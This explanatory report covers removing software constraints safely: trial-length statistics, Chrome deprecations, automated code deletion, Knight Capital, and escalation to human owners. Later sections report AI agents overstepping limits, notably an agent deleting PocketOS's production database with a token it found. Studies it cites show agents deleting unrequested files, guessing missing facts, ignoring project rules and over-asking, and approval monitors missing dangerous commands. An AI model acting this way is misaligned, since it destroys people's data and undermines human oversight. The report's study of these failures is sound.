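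Suppose a guard prevents something harmful λ times a year on average, at random moments. If a year is split into n short, equal intervals, each has a λ/n chance of containing such a case. The chance that a trial of T years contains none is (1 − λ/n)^(nT), which approaches e^(−λT) as the intervals get shorter. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, e^(−λT) must be 0.05. Then λT is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so the trial has to last about 3/λ years.

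| How often the guard matters | Cases a year (λ) | Chance that a two-week trial sees none | Trial needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 52 | 14% | 3 weeks |
| Every month | 12 | 63% | 3 months |
| Every year | 1 | 96% | 3 years |
| Every five years | 0.2 | 99% | 15 years |
| Every hundred years | 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 300 years |

Three quiet months are good evidence that a guard isn't needed every month, but almost no evidence that it isn't needed once every five years. Suppose an engineer thinks a guard is equally likely to be unnecessary or to be needed about once every five years. After three quiet months, she should still put the chance that it is needed at about 49%. If the two equally likely possibilities were instead that it is unnecessary or needed about once a month, the same three months would lower that chance to about 5%.

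Limiting a trial to a small share of traffic makes it safer but slower. If the guard is off for only 5% of traffic, the trial sees about 5% of the cases. For a guard that is needed once a month, the trial would have to run for five years to see as many cases as it would in three months on all traffic. Small trials can quickly reveal common problems, but rarer ones will probably appear only after the guard is off for everyone.

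The formula also assumes that cases arrive at random, and many don't. A single busy sale might provide a lot of evidence about the payment limit, whereas three months without a sale would provide none. If a guard matters only at the end of the financial year, the trial has to include that date.

Waiting fifteen years to delete a line of code is impractical, but an engineer can sometimes cause the rare event on purpose, for instance by cutting the power to a test copy of the system to see whether an old recovery check still matters. This works only if she can guess which event the constraint is for and the test copy behaves like the real system. Otherwise, a few more hours of searching for the rationale may be more useful than a few more months of trial.

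### How Chrome retires old features

The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, can't ask every website owner whether their site still needs an old feature, so they add a line of code that records when a page uses the feature. Chromium's *UseCounter Wiki* defines the published figure as the number of hits divided by the total number of page visits.

Chromium's *Blink principles of web compatibility* (2017) treats 0.1% of page visits as large, 0.001% as small but not trivial, and anything below about 0.00001% as generally trivial. People view around 771 billion pages in Chrome each month, so seriously breaking 0.0001% of them would frustrate somebody about every three seconds. Three of the project's designated reviewers must approve any significant change that would deliberately break websites. Between April 2013 and March 2017, the reviewers considered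 more than 200 such proposals and approved some plan for about 85%.

Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome* describes the usual stages of removing a browser feature. During deprecation, the feature still works, but the browser's developer tools show a warning to anyone whose site uses it. Chrome then turns the feature off by default, though websites that need more time can register to turn it back on temporarily. Once sites have stopped relying on the feature, engineers delete its code.

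Chrome is retiring XSLT, a language that turns data files into readable web pages. Chrome for Developers' *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser* sets out the schedule. Early warnings began in October 2025. The browser's test versions would start turning XSLT off in March 2026, and the stable version, which most people use, would follow on 17 November 2026. Websites and companies would be able to register from August 2026 to keep it longer. The developers' proposal, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, notes that Android apps that display web pages face the same risk as websites.

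In *Criteria for deprecation vs. removal*, a discussion among Chromium's engineers, one developer argues that warning people about a popular feature and then keeping it teaches them to ignore warnings.

Usage figures are a poor guide to how much harm a removal will do. Chromium dropped one use of the file-transfer protocol FTP, which appeared in 0.0003% of page visits, and received no complaints. It also removed a way to show locally stored files inside a page. That change affected only 0.0000008% of page visits, or about 6,000 a month at Chrome's current volume, but it broke some customers' systems so badly that Chromium needed emergency fixes. `showModalDialog`, a command that opened a window and paused the page until the user answered, appeared in under 0.006% of page visits. Removing it also caused a lot of trouble, because websites had no good substitute.

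The counters also miss some users. They receive no data from China, where the network blocks Google's servers, or from other browsers built on Chromium, and they probably undercount companies that turn off usage reports. Companies also rarely run the test versions. A test period without complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety, but even one or two complaints are a serious warning. Chromium's rule of thumb is to expect about 100 times as much trouble once the change reaches the stable version.

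The Chromium project once gave a new interface the name `Report`. A popular business application depended on that name being unused and broke when the stable version came out, so Chromium had to issue an emergency release. Since late 2022, the project's policy has been to put risky changes behind flags where possible, so that it can turn them off remotely.

### Automated removal at Meta, Google and Uber

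Meta, Google and Uber have automated much of the work of removing unused code. Their programmes mostly delete code and data rather than constraints, but they show how much evidence and whose approval a large company requires before deleting something.

Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes how SCARF removes code. Phil Norman (2023) describes Google's equivalent programme, Sensenmann, on Google's testing blog. Uber's Piranha deletes feature flags that are no longer needed, along with the code that only the unused setting would run. Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues report on a later version in *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language* (2024).

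| Programme | Evidence before deletion | Who approves | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, code | No use in a map of the code, in usage logs or in a text search | Engineers, except in some languages where SCARF merges the change itself | Over 100 million lines in five years |
| Meta, data | No code that refers to the data and no reads by live services | Nobody, though the responsible team can object | 12.8 million types of data in one year |
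| Google | No program includes the library, or the program has not run for a long time | Engineers who review the deletion | Nearly 5% of all C++ code |
| Uber | The flag has the same setting for everyone and nobody has changed it for a set period, such as 8 weeks | The flag's author | About 2,000 flags by 2020 |

A map of the code can miss some uses, because programs sometimes choose what to run by looking up a name. At Meta, a web address such as `/photos/` may start a piece of code that nothing else mentions directly. SCARF therefore also checks whether anyone requests that address, and searches for the code's name in plain text. The text search makes it keep some dead code, which Meta prefers to deleting live code. When SCARF began to analyse the whole map at once instead of one item at a time, it could delete groups of items that referred only to each other, and it removed nearly 50%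 more dead code from one of Meta's largest codebases.

Google's testing system runs a library's tests every day even if no real program uses the library, so if test runs counted as use, no tested library would ever be deleted. Sensenmann instead links each library to its own test and deletes both if nothing else uses them. But it can't always determine which library a test belongs to, and may have to guess from how similar their names are.

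Norman gives the example of a program that last ran over a year ago. A year of records will probably show a run of a program that people need three times a year, but a program needed at random times, on average once every two years, has a 61% chance of sitting idle all year. Google keeps a list of exceptions that Sensenmann must leave alone, including programs that run where it can't record them. Reviewers can also reject a deletion. Some engineers dislike receiving automatic proposals to delete their work.

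Meta has the same problem with features for events that happen once every few years. Its *Automating product deprecation* (2023) argues that it is usually better to delete the code and build something new for the next event. That is reasonable for a feature, since the company will know when it needs one, but a guard against a rare failure is different because nobody will know in time that it needs to be rebuilt.

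The same post explains why the order of deletion matters. If engineers delete a data table before the code that writes to it, the code may create new data that they have to clean up. SCARF works out the order but leaves some decisions to people. For example, if an address belonging to a discontinued product still receives one request a day, an engineer has to decide whether that is little enough to ignore.

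At Uber, a person has to approve each flag deletion that Piranha proposes. InfoQ reported in 2020 that the company had over 6,000 flags, and Barik and colleagues found that the engineer who wrote a flag had sometimes changed teams or left. Between April and November 2023, the later version of Piranha proposed 4,701 deletions. Engineers merged 1,431 (30%), and another 1,410 had passed every automatic check but were still waiting for review. Engineers rejected 182 because the flag was still in use, about one in ten of the proposals they had acted on. Without human review, some of those 182 deletions could have ended experiments that were still running.

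Ketkar and colleagues also examined 233 of the 1,979 proposals that had failed automatic checks. In 23 of these, the tool had deleted too much and the program no longer compiled. In most of the others, the cleanup was incomplete, or leftover code had made a test fail. The automatic checks are good at catching broken code, but they can't determine whether an experiment is over.

Meta does the opposite with data, treating a team's silence as consent. This avoids a backlog like Uber's, and is easier to defend because the period of blocked access gives the team a second chance to notice. But a ticket is little protection if the team no longer exists or receives fifty tickets a day.

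None of the three companies reports how many wrong deletions reached users, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Meta admits that some incorrect deletions reached production. The totals are also unclear. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) can be read as claiming 104 million deleted lines in a single year, whereas Meta's blog posts give over 100 million in five years.

Lack of use is also weaker evidence against a constraint than against ordinary code. A check that has blocked nothing for three years may be there for a rare event, like the rule about nuclear accidents. It may also be the reason nobody attempts what it blocks.

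### Knight Capital's reused flag

In 2012, leftover code and a reused flag cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million in one morning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock markets, investigated and set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

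Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight stopped using one of the router's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. This removed the only thing that made Power Peg stop, but nobody noticed because the feature was not in use.

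In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, it installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

The programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the orders correctly, but on the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer had the counter. It made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

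Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Staff made the problem worse when they tried to roll back the change. While looking for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers still had Power Peg, and customers' orders still carried the flag, so all eight servers could now run Power Peg. The old version had been safe only as long as nobody used the flag. A team that relies on rolling back therefore has to test the old version with the data and settings it will receive after the change.

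The seven years without trouble after Knight moved the counter were no evidence that Power Peg could run safely without it, because Power Peg wasn't running. Installing the new code over several days didn't help either, because customers couldn't send orders to the new programme until it opened. Knight could have installed the code on all eight servers, checked each one, and then accepted a few orders while someone compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in. Giving the flag a new name would also have prevented the accident, because the eighth server would not have recognised it.

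The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation, or a retest in 2005, could have revealed the problem. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### What staging cannot protect

Engineers run small trials on the assumption that any harm will be small too. In the payment case, suppose a flag lets 5% of payments bypass the limit of 40. When 60 payments arrive in a second, 3 bypass the limit and 40 others pass through it, so the processor receives 43 and nothing happens. When the engineer widens the trial to 25%, 15 bypass the limit and the processor receives 55. It suspends the account for every customer, including the 75% who were not in the trial. The smaller trial didn't reveal this danger because the harm begins only above a threshold. She can sometimes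 find such thresholds by calculating the total load before each stage, but only if she knows that a ceiling exists.

Staging also can't undo permanent effects. Suppose an engineer disables a check that stops the retailer from emailing people who have unsubscribed. With 500,000 unsubscribed customers, a 1% trial sends 5,000 unwanted emails, and turning the check back on won't recall them. That may be tolerable, but if the check prevents a program from sending patients' records to the wrong hospital, even one mistake is serious. In such cases the engineer can run the trial on a copy of the system, or have the program record what it would have sent without sending it.

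Some harm appears only after the trial has ended. If accountants look for duplicate refunds every three months, an engineer who turns off the check that prevents them and watches for two weeks will see nothing wrong, even if the shop pays dozens of refunds twice. She has to wait long enough for a duplicate to occur, and then up to three months more for the accountants to find it. Until then, she also needs to keep the records that would let the shop recover the money.

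The people harmed by a removal may not appear in the measurements. Kharichev (2026), in *Request to retain XSLT support due to telecom CPE architecture*, objected that many telecoms devices use XSLT to display their settings in a browser and that nobody can upgrade them. An engineer might open such a page once a year, when a connection has failed, on a network that reports nothing to Google, and find it blank. Chrome's staged plan gave Kharichev time to object, but its counters would probably not have counted these devices. Before a trial, it helps to list who could be affected and ask how each of them would complain to the people running it.

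Security checks are the hardest to test this way, because attackers look for a weakness and return once they find one. If a flag disables a login check for a random 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. If the flag applies to 1% of accounts instead, the attacker can try many accounts and keep using one that works.

A trial with no detected attacks is also hard to interpret, because an attack may not have happened yet or may have left no trace. The record from before the trial can mislead too, since the guard may have deterred attackers. A better test is to have security specialists attack a copy of the system with the guard turned off. If they get in, the company knows it needs the guard. If they fail after a week, a more patient attacker might still succeed.

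## Referring the decision to a human owner

When even one failure would be serious, an engineer can't test a constraint by switching it off for a few customers. Someone has to decide on incomplete evidence and deal with the consequences. An agent lacks the authority to make that decision, so it has to refer it to the owner and leave the constraint in place until the owner decides.

The agent first has to notice that the decision belongs to somebody else. The decision usually does if the agent can't find the constraint's purpose, or if restoring the constraint wouldn't undo the harm from removing it. The agent then finds the owner, asks a question she can answer, and works on something else while it waits. When she replies, the agent does only what she approved and records her answer next to the constraint so that nobody has to ask again.

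### Finding the owner

Many projects on GitHub have a file called `CODEOWNERS`, which lists the people responsible for each group of files:

```
*               @shop/platform-team
payments.conf   @shop/payments-managers
```

The last matching line takes precedence, so here the payments managers own the settings file and the platform team owns everything else. GitHub requests a review from the listed people when a pull request changes their files, and a project can block the change until one of them approves.

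A company may also keep a service catalogue, which lists its running services and the team responsible for each. The catalogue helps when the person who maintains a file isn't responsible for the consequences of changing it. For example, an engineer on the platform team may maintain `payments.conf` but have no say over the contract with the payment processor.

If neither list helps, the agent can search the version history for the last person who changed the limit itself, ignoring commits that only reformatted the file. That person may remember why the company chose 40, but may never have had the authority to change it. The agent should ask for the reason and for the name of whoever has that authority.

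The owner of a regulation is normally the agency that issued it. Notices in the US Federal Register name an official to contact about the rule. That official can explain the rule but usually can't repeal it.

### A request for the payment limit

Suppose the retailer never wrote a decision record for its limit, and the agent has found only an old commit. It could send this request:

> To the payments manager: Should we delete the limit of 40 payment requests a second (line 12 of `payments.conf`)? Please choose one of these options by Friday 16 October: (A) keep 40; (B) ask the processor for its current ceiling, then choose a new limit; or (C) delete the limit. The evidence favours B. During sales, about 60 payments arrive each second, so after a minute 1,200 customers are waiting, the last of them for another 30 seconds. We searched the file's full history and all issues and pull requests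 that mention the setting. A commit from March 2024 added the limit, with the message "limit to 40/s after processor suspended us". We still don't know whether the processor suspends shops, above what rate, or why the engineer chose 40. We can't learn this from our tests, because the test processor never suspends anyone. If we delete the limit, an engineer can restore the line in a minute, but that would not lift a suspension. If nobody replies, the limit stays at 40, and the head of operations gets this request on Monday 19 October.

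The list of searches lets the manager spot a missed source, such as the contract in her own filing cabinet. The lettered options prevent an ambiguous reply. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever an agent stopped to ask a question during a simulated task. The agents acted after 97.5% of simple permission questions. They acted after only 65% of questions that offered an alternative and a third of questions about timing, because a plain yes didn't answer those questions.

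An agent can also read too much into a reply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second model, instead of the user, checks risky actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's shared history. Similarly, if the payments manager replies that 48 would be fine, she hasn't agreed to deleting the limit.

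The request should go in an issue or another place that outlasts the agent's session.

### When the owner is missing, divided or silent

If a constraint has no owner, the agent has to ask who should own it. A sensible choice is whoever would have to deal with the harm, which for the payment limit means the person the processor would phone. A manager has to appoint the owner. An engineer who wants the limit gone shouldn't become its owner just because nobody else has claimed it.

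If the only owner listed for a file in `CODEOWNERS` has left the company and lost access to the project, GitHub doesn't assign her a review, so the file is left unprotected, which is easy to miss. Listing a team or role instead avoids this. The former owner can no longer approve anything, but it can still be worth asking her why the constraint exists.

When a line in `CODEOWNERS` lists several owners, GitHub accepts approval from any one of them. A platform engineer who wants a faster checkout could therefore approve a change that the payments manager would have refused. If a removal could harm several teams, each team should approve it, or the company should name one person with the final say. The request should also list everyone who received it, so that nobody can ask one owner after another until somebody approves.

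Sometimes the owner doesn't know the reason either. She can still phone the processor, approve a cautious trial, or knowingly accept the risk. If she accepts it, the record should state that nobody knew the limit's purpose, because a later reader might otherwise assume she had checked.

Silence is harder to interpret, because the owner may agree, be on holiday or have missed the message. Suppose the queue costs the shop $200 a day in lost sales, a suspension would cost $50,000, and the manager is away for ten days. Waiting for her costs $2,000, so deleting the limit without her is cheaper on average only if there is less than a 4% chance that it is live. Given the old commit message, the chance is much higher than that. But if she never replies, waiting costs $73,000 in a year, more than the suspension would.

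If the owner doesn't reply by the deadline, the safest default is to keep the constraint and pass the request to somebody else. If the system only kept the constraint, an owner could block any removal by ignoring messages. Removing it without a reply would reward a requester whose message nobody notices.

Going ahead without a reply can still be reasonable when the people affected are likely to see the request and somebody can fully reverse the removal. Projects at the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source software, call this lazy consensus and usually allow about three days for objections. Meta also treats silence as consent when it deletes unused data. Similarly, under the EU's Services Directive, a business generally gets its permit if the authority misses the deadline for answering its application, except where the public interest requires otherwise.

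### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car-rental firms, without asking anyone. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent belonged to the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it met a credential mismatch (a problem with the login details). It decided on its own to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup's Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports instead that somebody had asked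 the agent to fix the mismatch. Crane's account is first-hand, and nobody asked for a deletion in either version.

The agent needed a token, a code that gives a program access much as a password does. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one command, which deleted the production data in nine seconds.

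In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. He also confirms that a deletion sent by a program took effect at once, whereas one made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

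According to Crane, Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules were already in force, and one rule banned destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. The rule's purpose clearly extended to deleting a volume, although its wording covered only Git commands. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the company receiving a destructive command should require a confirmation the agent can't supply itself, for instance by text message.

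The first reports overstated the permanent loss. Crane wrote on 25 April that Railway stored backups on the same volume as the data, so the deletion took both, and that PocketOS was running on a three-month-old copy. People were arriving to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces his message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab states that PocketOS got all of it back, and explains that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable but that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Those 30 minutes don't include the time before he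 stepped in, when PocketOS's customers had to work without three months of records.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it wrote what he calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. The confession isn't evidence of the agent's reasons, because a language model writes a likely answer to the question it is given, and a founder's angry question about a deleted database makes an apology likely. Some of the confession's claims can be checked. For example, a log of the session would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, which it said it had never read. Its statement that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging is an explanation written afterwards, like the reasons models supply for old design decisions.

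Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a similar case. An agent hit a login error partway through a task and searched settings files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. In both cases the login error was a constraint, and one message would probably have reached the developer who could have dealt with it.

### How closely people read what they approve

Many coding agents can ask for permission before each command, but the request goes to the person running the agent, who may not own the constraint. A developer could approve the deletion of the payment limit without the payments manager knowing.

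Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

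The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding a tired human reviewer would have helped little. These results support a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers were working in a test environment, where a wrong click had no consequences for them. An engineer might read more carefully if her own database were at stake. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the check missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

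Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% admitted that they still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others, so knowing the danger was evidently not enough to prevent it. The sample wasn't representative, but people seem unlikely to exaggerate their own carelessness.

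*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt usually shows a command but not its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

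People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports figures from an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study as republished by The Greek Courier, cautions that some of this increase may only reflect people changing a default setting they disliked. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching and interrupting works well when an agent drifts off course slowly, but it would hardly have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

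### Whether agents ask when they should

If people can't be relied on to catch a bad command, it matters more that agents stop at the right moments. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 software and database tasks, each of which depended on three to five facts that were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could ask a simulated human for these facts. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models on the database tasks, solved 91% of them within three attempts when it had all the facts, but under 40% when it had to ask. On the software tasks, no model solved more than about one in eight when it had to ask.

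Trinh and colleagues use an F1 score, which penalises asking too many questions as well as too few. Recall is the share of missing facts the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. If an agent asks 50 questions and four are relevant, covering four of five missing facts, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / (0.8 + 0.08), or about 15%.

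OpenAI's models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. On the database tasks, Claude found 61% of the gaps when it could examine the database and 11% when it could read only the task description, which supports searching before escalating. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward for relevant questions and a penalty for irrelevant ones. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it hadn't trained on.

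The simulated human always knew the answer and replied at once, so these tests are easier than writing to a busy manager. They also test requests for missing facts, whereas an agent may know every fact about the payment limit and still need permission. Pochampally tested permission with 156 short scenarios, such as moving a file to the bin or deleting it permanently. All ten models chose to ask less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a model's answer to "should you ask first?" is a poor guide to whether it will ask.

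Explicit rules helped a great deal. When a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models Pochampally tested were right in at least 97% of cases. Those tests used simple cases in which the rule plainly applied. The PocketOS deletion, which seems to conflict with this result, was a less clear case because the agent had a rule about Git and a problem with storage.

Vague instructions are more dangerous than specific ones. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents operational tasks that varied in detail, for example naming the exact item to delete or just "the old one". The agents acted on the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, though in one passage of the paper the percentages cover only runs in which the agent acted. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or production system hardly made the agents more hesitant.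 The researchers had switched off permission prompts, so only the agents' own judgement could stop them.

Agents can also ask too much. Pochampally describes a test called SteerBench-Work, in which models judged proposed actions and wrongly held up permitted work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work. Answering 60 routine prompts at 20 seconds each takes a developer 20 minutes, and by the end she is much less likely to notice a dangerous one.

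Fewer prompts would therefore help, but even at the start of a session Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. The form of the question may matter more. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may reject more plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. The request to the payments manager is more like a plan than a prompt, because it gives her the evidence and a real choice. These studies measured the responses of people running an agent, not of an owner elsewhere in the company, so it is untested whether owners decide better with such requests.

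## What coding agents do with constraints they did not write

The agent sends the payments manager a request about her limit only if it first recognises that the limit isn't its own to remove. In experiments, coding agents often start editing before they have read the files that would show them this. Some then delete code that people still need, some leave in code that developers wanted removed, and some do both in the same task.

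### Whether agents look for a project's rules

Many open-source projects now have rules about AI-written contributions. Some ban them, while others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks, or have a person do a step such as opening the pull request. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents find and follow such rules when nobody mentions them. They registered their analysis plan before the main experiments, which kept them from choosing their measures after seeing the results.

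The researchers gave four agents 106 real bugs to fix in copies of 49 projects. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In tasks where the agent's software did not load the relevant rule automatically, the agents opened the file containing it unprompted in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). When an agent broke a rule, the researchers sent it one message naming the rule and asking it to fix the submission. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four agents.

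| Rule | Runs that followed it unprompted | Violations fixed after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Do not contribute AI-written code | 0% | 0% to 23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17% to 40% | 55% to 97% |
| Run the required checks | 4% to 92% | 90% to 100% |
| Leave a certain step to a person | 0% | 0% to 33% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents will add a step to their work but rarely undo the work. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases where the message quoted the ban and asked it to withdraw. This is a bad sign for escalation, which also requires an agent to leave a task unfinished. But each agent had only nine or ten valid runs with a step reserved for a person, so an agent that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to about a third. The agents were also working for a user who had asked for the fix, in a test copy where a "contribution" was only a set of commits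 and a draft description.

Telling agents to look up the rules doesn't reliably work either. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the contributor guidelines of 12 projects into 823 rules that software can check. They told agents where to find the guidelines and asked them to read these before starting. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. They searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs and broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work. Putting all the rules in one local file improved compliance by 8.75% on average, so agents also break rules they don't have to search for.

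Most of these rules concern documentation, style and tests, and breaking one does far less harm than deleting a payment limit. Some of the reported violations may be errors by the checking software, since human reviewers accepted only 87.2% of the checks they sampled.

An agent that lacks a fact may guess it. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, withheld facts that an edit depended on, and agents invented the missing file or guessed the missing value. Depending on the model, agents reported that they were stuck in anywhere from none to all of the trials.

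### Deleting one irrelevant file

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within the bounds of a task. In one task, an agent has to delete a single irrelevant file from a package, which is a folder of related source files. The researchers took 1,050 packages of two to nine files each and moved a file from an unrelated project into each one. They tell the agent which package to clean up but not which file to delete.

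An agent can identify the stray file by checking its imports, the lines that load code from other files. These imports fail because they refer to code in another project, and no file in the new project should depend on the stray one. An agent that goes by file names might delete `limits.py` from a payments package because it looks out of place, and the service would then fail to start. Do and colleagues report that agents skipped the import check and removed the wrong file.

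The main results combine this task with three others: deleting a named file, moving a function to a new file, and moving one to an existing file. The table shows how often each agent deleted a file it wasn't asked to delete, and how often a model judged that it had failed the task.

| Agent | Model | Unrequested deletion | Failed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.5% |
| smolagents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 40.5% |
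| smolagents | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 17.5% | 41.5% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0% | 25.0% |
| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| Agno | GPT-5 | 12.0% | 72.0% |
| Agno | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Agno | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.0% |

A low deletion rate doesn't always mean an agent was careful. Agno with Gemini made the fewest unrequested deletions but failed most of its tasks, and an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to delete the wrong thing. Claude Code almost never failed but still deleted something it shouldn't have in about one task in eight. The failure rates are rough because the judge agreed with human reviewers in only 72% of cases.

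In 18.5% to 67.5% of these file tasks, the agent did not read the right files. This range probably overstates how often agents ignored dependencies, because it also counts agents that read more files than they needed. The benchmark's highest figure, 98.5%, has the same problem and comes from tasks in which agents ran or tested a function.

All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The software around the model also matters, since the same model made very different numbers of unrequested deletions in different agents. Do and colleagues tried two remedies with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first was written rules, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files first. With these rules, unrequested deletions averaged over all task types in the benchmark fell from 7.0% to 4.5% for OpenHands but rose from 3.3% to 5.0% for smolagents. The second remedy combined rules with special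 tools, including one that traces which files refer to each other, and lowered the rate to 4.4% for OpenHands and 2.5% for smolagents.

### Pruning log statements

A log statement records an event while a program runs, such as a rejected payment. Anyone who deletes one has to work out whether somebody still needs it, just as they would with a constraint, although a log statement doesn't block anything. In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' decisions with those of developers and counted both the log statements that agents wrongly deleted and those they wrongly kept.

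The researchers collected 387 cases in which developers of Python and Java projects had removed logging code between mid-2021 and mid-2026. Each agent received the old source file and a description of the change's purpose, which said that at least some logging had to be removed but not which statements or how many. They tested Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two open-source agents, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, each with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

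Nearly all the agents' code was valid, but only 26.1% to 35.9% of results removed the same logging code as the developers had, and only 11.1% to 19.6% did so while also leaving unrelated code alone. In 49.9% to 64.9% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, the agent removed logging that the developers had kept. In 39.3% to 54.0%, it kept logging that they had removed.

Codex tended to keep too much, with 514 missed removals and 291 extra ones, while Claude Code tended to remove too much, with 357 missed and 726 extra. Claude Code removed too much in 64.9% of its tasks and too little in 41.1%. Those shares add up to 106%, so it made both mistakes in at least 6% of tasks.

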